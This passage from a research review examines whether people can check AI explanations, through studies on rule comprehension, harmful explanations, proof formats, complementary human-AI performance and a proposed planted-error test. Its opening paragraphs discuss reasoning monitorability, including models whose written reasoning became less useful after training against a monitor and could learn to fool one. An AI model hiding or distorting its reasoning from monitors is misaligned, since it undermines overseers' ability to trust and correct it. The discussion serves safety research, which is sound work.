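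Later work has tried to strengthen the connection between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model when its answer depends on its individual steps. However, a model that follows its written steps closely will also follow wrong ones, and in their results the models that depended most on their steps were also more likely to go along with a user's mistaken suggestion.

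Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that carries information about its own output. Training uses no monitor, so the model cannot learn to fool one, as it might under a penalty like Google's. They tested the reward on three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, in one case because of training against a monitor, and the reasoning became more useful in all three. In models without such damage, the reward helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

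What a model displays can carry information about its output without explaining it. For example, one graph network displayed a carbon atom for every mutagenic molecule, which revealed its answer but not the reason for it. One could test written reasoning for the same fault by changing a fact in the puzzle, such as making Ben the cousin of Eric, and checking whether the answer changes and whether the steps change in the right place.

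## Testing whether people can check the explanation

Only experiments with people can show whether readers can apply a rule, follow a path or notice a false step. A proof that a rule is sound does not help a reader who misapplies the rule. Many experiments that seem to test these abilities measure something easier, such as whether people like the explanation.

### Applying a rule to new cases

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines the *comprehensibility* of a set of rules as how accurately, on average, people can apply them to new cases after studying the rules briefly. The idea comes from school reading tests, which ask pupils questions about a text instead of asking whether they understood it. Measuring comprehensibility this way tests whether people can check an explanation, because someone who can apply a rule can work out what it predicts and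 compare that with the network's output.

In their first trial, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog looked at a family tree and at definitions like this one:

```
p(x, y)  ← p1(x, z) ∧ p1(z, y)
p1(x, y) ← q1(x, y)
p1(x, y) ← q2(x, y)
```

If q1 means "father" and q2 means "mother", then p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent". Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", and the others saw only q1 and q2. Half of each student's problems included the helper predicate p1, and the other half defined p without it. For each of four relations, the students answered seven questions, such as whether p holds between two particular people, and tried to say what p means.

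| | Students who named p correctly | Their score out of 7 | Students who named it wrongly | Their score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

The rest gave no name. "Ancestor" was the hardest because its definition refers to itself, in that a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor. Students who misnamed it did little better than chance. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get 2.5 of those right on average.

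Muggleton and colleagues conclude that familiar names make rules easier to understand. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks because, as they point out, answering the questions may have helped students work out the name. Telling students to think of a name before answering did not improve their scores. The helper predicate didn't help in general either. The only sign of a benefit was for the longest definition, great-grandparent, when the other names were also meaningless (p = 0.09). These results are discouraging for methods such as LogicXGNN, which invent predicates and number them.

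The second trial used a relation that almost no participants discovered from examples alone. Its rules had the same structure as "grandparent", but the researchers presented them as made-up chemistry. Twenty-two students first studied examples and tried to work out when a reaction was "exothermic". Thirteen of them wrote down a rule, and one got it right. The other 21 students averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. They then saw rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24.

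A separate group of 21, who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33. This score is fairer to compare with 1.76, because the first group had already practised on the questions. But 1.76 is lower than guessing would give, so many students probably answered "don't know", and some of the gain may have come from students being more willing to answer.

Metagol searches for rules directly and contains no neural network. The rules it finds are the model, so the trial could not test whether an explanation matches what a network does.

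### Rules that make people worse

A rule can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the effect of an explanation as a difference:

```
effect = accuracy after studying examples with explanations
       − accuracy after studying examples alone
```

The explanation is beneficial if the result is positive and harmful if it is negative. Participants played the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses in disguise. Players take turns occupying nine territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well, so the disguise was necessary.

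The researchers took the strategy from a rule-learning program and explained it in words and pictures. For example, to win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two "pairs" and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third place is empty. The researchers recruited 90 people online and analyzed the results of the 58 with mid-range initial scores. Half of these 58 received explanations during training. All 58 then chose moves in new positions without help.

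The explanations had no clear effect on scores for positions that a player could win in one move. For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, its scores fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). Because there were three kinds of position to compare, the evidence for the benefit is modest, and it is weaker than the evidence for harm.

Ai and colleagues explain this with two limits, which they call a "cognitive window". One concerns learning. They treat a learner as someone searching through possible sets of rules and estimate the number of possibilities as

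m^n · p^((1+j)n)

where n is the number of rules, m the number of templates for a rule, p the number of predicates and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. For this game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2. Two rules then give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. When participants described their strategies, online recruits rarely expressed more than two rules' worth of the three-move strategy, and students rarely more than four. The full strategy has seven. People who remembered only part of it apparently did worse than people who had worked out something of their own.

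The other limit is the working memory needed to apply a rule, which the researchers estimate by counting the symbols a person would have to process. If applying the rule takes as much working memory as solving the problem directly, the rule cannot help. This would explain the results for one-move positions, where "make the move that wins" saves no effort.

The account is plausible, but the researchers used the same trial to estimate the limits of two and four rules and to confirm them. The limits may also be looser for someone checking an explanation, who can usually keep it in view, while players of the Island Game had to remember theirs. Nobody in these trials tried to apply rules like the sound ones for averaging graph networks, which have 11 conditions on average.

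Teaching the parts in a good order may help with long explanations. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people without programming experience to sort objects by weight. Those who learned to merge two sorted groups before learning to sort understood sorting better than those who learned in the opposite order. Some also rediscovered efficient methods that divide the problem into smaller ones.

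### Explanations written by language models

In these trials, people had written the explanation templates, which takes work for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether language models could do this work instead. Participants had to choose the most informative first test for finding the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. With eight suspect gates, the best test splits them into two groups of four, because either result eliminates half. Participants then faced the same kind of problem with blocked water pipes and with a search through an ordered list.

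The analysis covered 144 people. Forty learned from examples alone, 62 also received explanations written by language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. In the planned comparison, the three groups did not differ significantly in any of the three settings (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water and 0.41 for lists).

The researchers then divided participants by their score on the first question. Among the 56 who scored well on it, the experts' explanations led to clearly better results on circuits than examples alone, while the language models' explanations made no measurable difference. This analysis was exploratory and averaged fewer than 20 people per group, so it needs repeating.

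The result about ratings is more secure. Three language models, two of which also wrote explanations for the study, had judged the machine-written explanations better than the hand-made templates from earlier trials, including the Island Game. They praised the context and detail, which may be what made the explanations harder to use. The explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models might write better ones, but a high score from another language model would not show that they were better.

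### Explanations that look right

Several experiments collect people's opinions instead of measuring their performance. Sadeghian and colleagues compared their rule learner DRUM with its predecessor Neural LP by asking two computer science students to read each system's rules about families, from highest to lowest confidence, and mark the first wrong one. The students did not know which system had produced which list.

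| Rules before the first error | Neural LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| Father | 2 | 5 |
| Sister | 3 | 10 |
| Uncle | 6 | 6 |

DRUM's lists start with more rules that look true of families. The students had no information about either network's predictions, so they could not judge whether the networks used the rules. Tests of DRUM on other datasets showed that a list of its chains can be a poor guide to what it predicts. The students could also have missed errors that appear only in odd cases, such as the rule that makes Ann her own sister.

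In a survey in *KGExplainer* (2024), students and professors saw predicted family links, each with four explanations from different methods, and chose the one that best explained why the model had made the prediction. In 65 of 78 answers (83.3%), they chose the connected subgraph from the paper's own method. But they saw only the link and the explanations, so they had to choose the reason that would have persuaded *them*.

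How useful people find an explanation can be unrelated to how much it matters to the network. *SalKG* (2021) measured how much a knowledge graph contributed to a model's answers to commonsense questions, then asked people to rate how useful the graphs were. Graphs that mattered a lot to the model received an average score of 0.929, and graphs that mattered little received 0.935. People saw only three paths from each graph, and the paper notes that these may not have been typical.

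High ratings also don't show that readers can check an explanation. *GraphXAIN* (2024), which turns subgraphs into short written stories, asked machine learning researchers and practitioners how much they agreed with eight statements, including some about trust, satisfaction and how convincing the explanation was. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could score highly on all of these. A better score for checking would rise when readers trust true explanations and fall when they trust false ones.

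*GnnXemplar* (2025) compared written rules with pictures of subgraphs by asking which better helped people understand the same network. The written rules could mention keywords and other node properties that a picture has no room for, so although the two were supposed to differ only in form, a preference for text might just be a preference for more information.

### Guessing what the network will do

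A more demanding test is to have people predict the network's outputs. Two groups see some inputs with the network's outputs, and one group also sees explanations. Both groups then guess the outputs for new inputs. If the explanations are true of the network and people can use them, the group that saw them should do better. The new inputs have to include cases like alice's, in which a crude rule gives a different answer from the network.

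Kumar, Ganesan and colleagues (2022) report in *Automated Evaluation of GNN Explanations with Neuro Symbolic Reasoning* that they had used this test on graph networks "with mixed results". Subgraphs rarely helped people understand the model from a few examples, and even developers struggled to say which explanations were acceptable. In one study they gave up on asking people to predict the network's output and asked them to guess an explanation instead. They propose screening explanations with a logic program before any person sees them. The program checks whether a prediction follows from accepted facts, so it tests the prediction more than the explanation of the network.

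*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) showed participants the network's predictions for a large graph, for a subgraph offered as the explanation, and for that subgraph with a part removed. Participants then rated how well the subgraph reproduced the original prediction and how important the missing part was. These questions at least address whether the explanation describes the network, and the predictions gave participants the means to answer them. The study still collected ratings, although one could score them against the differences between the predictions.

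Pictures of graphs are hard to read. Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* that the same subgraph can be drawn in ways that look quite different, so two identical explanations may look different. They found only two papers that tried to make explanations of graph networks accessible to experts in other fields. In one, on finding new uses for drugs, the experts did not find the system's simplified overview useful and asked for more specific details.

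### Proofs as trees and as text

Logical proofs are easier to test because everybody can agree on which steps are valid. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues) reports four studies, with 398 participants in total, on how to display proofs. A proof can appear as a tree, with each conclusion joined to the statements it follows from, or as a paragraph of text.

In the first study, 16 university students with some training in logic thought aloud on video as they worked through medical proofs, including one with the absurd conclusion that amputating a finger is amputating a hand. A logic expert judged from each recording how well the student had understood the proofs. Students rated the short versions as easier than the long ones. When they ranked the four formats from 1 (easiest) to 4, the median rank was 1.5 for short trees, 2 each for long trees and short texts,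 and 3.5 for long texts.

Some students spotted the false medical premise without reading the proof. Spotting a false premise is useful in practice, since a proof checker would accept it, but these students' answers didn't show whether they could follow the steps. Later studies therefore used invented words, in sentences such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes".

In the second study, 101 people decided which conclusions followed from a list of statements and which statements could fill a gap in a proof tree. More than half had never worked with propositional logic. On average they scored 16 out of 24, while guessing would have given about 12. So after a short introduction, people without training can follow formal proofs to some extent, but many make frequent errors. Scores on a general test of reasoning ability accounted for 30% of the variation in their results.

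Across the studies, most people preferred short trees, but the format did not affect how well they performed. Alrabbaa and colleagues also found no evidence that the format people understood best depended on their logical ability. In a smaller study in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), ten people who often work with such logics compared two automatically generated proofs. Six found one easier, one preferred the other, and three saw no difference. Asking readers which proof they prefer therefore seems a poor way to find out which one they can check.

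### When an explanation improves a decision

Doctors and lenders usually want to make better decisions, and may not care about understanding a network for its own sake. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with this only if it lets the person verify the answer. Their standard is *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They collected 29 results from experiments and classified each explanation by whether it allowed verification:

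| Could people verify the answer? | Did the team beat both the person and the AI? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but it also did so without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

Most of the 21 failures involved lists of important features or highlighted words, for tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Such explanations can lead people to accept a wrong answer because the AI gives a believable reason for it, or to reject a right answer because the AI gives a bad reason. Explanations can also make people trust an AI more, regardless of how good the explanations are.

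The maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which used highlighted paths, is the clearest of the five successes and the only one that involves spatial relations. The other four involved answering questions, for instance with a passage that a person could read to confirm the answer.

The table fits the argument perfectly, but that is partly a reason for caution, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification while they could see the outcomes. They also write that verification is a matter of degree, but the table's column has only yes and no. In a stronger test, other people would classify the explanations before anyone knew the results.

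An example of theirs shows how much verification could achieve. Avery sorts pictures into 1,000 classes with 80% accuracy, and an AI manages only 10%. If Avery can always tell when the AI is right, the team gets the AI's 10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Even a very weak AI would help if Avery caught all of its wrong answers. Suppose the AI is right 10% of the time, Avery alone is right 80% of the time, and Avery accepts one in ten of the AI's wrong answers. The accuracy becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 75%, which is worse than Avery alone. The benefit disappears once Avery accepts about 3% of the wrong answers, so a study of verification has to measure how often people miss errors.

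One objection is that people also use explanations to debug and audit systems. The rule that classed everything in a university dataset as a publication would not help anyone verify a single answer, but an auditor could see from it that the network should not be trusted with that label. Fok and Weld reply that their claim covers only single decisions and add that faithful explanations may gradually teach people what an AI can do.

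That reply leaves less to disagree about than it first seems. An auditor also needs to verify a claim, but one about the network rather than the world. For graph networks that cannot withdraw predictions, running the network on a rule's smallest datasets gives evidence for such a claim, and a second auditor can repeat the test.

More recent experiments are only indirectly relevant to the argument. The 2025 trial with circuits measured whether people learned a strategy, and they had no recommendation to verify. OpenAI's prover-verifier games are more relevant, because people with limited time found it easier to judge solutions from a model trained to produce checkable ones. But the problems were mathematical, where a correct derivation is enough to establish the answer.

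### A test with planted errors

The experiments above suggest a test that measures checking directly, by giving people answers and explanations that are sometimes wrong. Family relations are a good subject, since the right answers are known and most people understand the rules. The network should be one with a faithful set of rules, such as MMDRUM, so that the true explanation is also known. The test could then go as follows:

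1. Train the network on data that include a deliberately false rule, so that it makes some wrong predictions.
2. Collect right and wrong predictions, each with the rule that the network applied.
3. Alter half of the rules in each group. For instance, write "sibling" where the network requires "sister". In a case about an aunt, the altered rule still gives the network's answer.
4. Give participants the family's facts, the answer and the explanation, and let them change the facts and run the network again. Without this, they could not tell whether the network requires a sister.
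5. Ask two separate questions: is the answer right, and does the explanation describe the network? Record the time taken.
6. Give another group the same cases and tools without explanations, and ask only about the answer.

The results that follow are invented to show how the scoring works. Suppose there are three groups of 20 people. Each person judges 20 cases, and a quarter of the answers are wrong. One group sees no explanations, another sees long rules and the third sees short rules.

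| Invented results | No explanation | Long rules | Short rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (detection) | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 60 of 300 | 120 of 300 | 45 of 300 |
| Detection rate minus false alarm rate | 30 points | 30 points | 55 points |
| Median time per case | 40 seconds | 95 seconds | 45 seconds |

Only the short rules improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The long rules made people more suspicious of every answer and took more than twice as long. If the researchers reported only detection, both kinds of rule would seem equally helpful.

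How useful these checks are in practice depends on how often the network is wrong. If it errs in 5% of cases, 1,000 answers contain 50 errors. People would catch 35 of them with either the short or the long rules, but they would also reject about 143 right answers with the short rules and 380 with the long ones. Whether checking is worthwhile with either set depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much work a second look takes.

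The question about the explanation needs its own table, with right and wrong answers kept apart:

| Invented results | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered explanations rejected | 15% | 60% |
| True explanations rejected | 5% | 50% |

These participants rejected explanations mostly because the answers were wrong. Within each column, altering the explanation raised the rejection rate by only 10 percentage points. If the researchers had altered explanations only where the answer was wrong, they would have compared 60% with 5% and reported a difference of 55 points. The third step therefore alters half of the rules in each group.

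A small sample could still give a misleading detection rate. A rate of 70 out of 100 has a margin of error of about 9 points even if all the judgements are independent. Here, the 100 judgements come from 20 people who each judge five wrong answers. A careful reader will tend to catch several, so the true margin is probably wider. Adding people would reduce the margin more reliably than giving the same 20 more cases.
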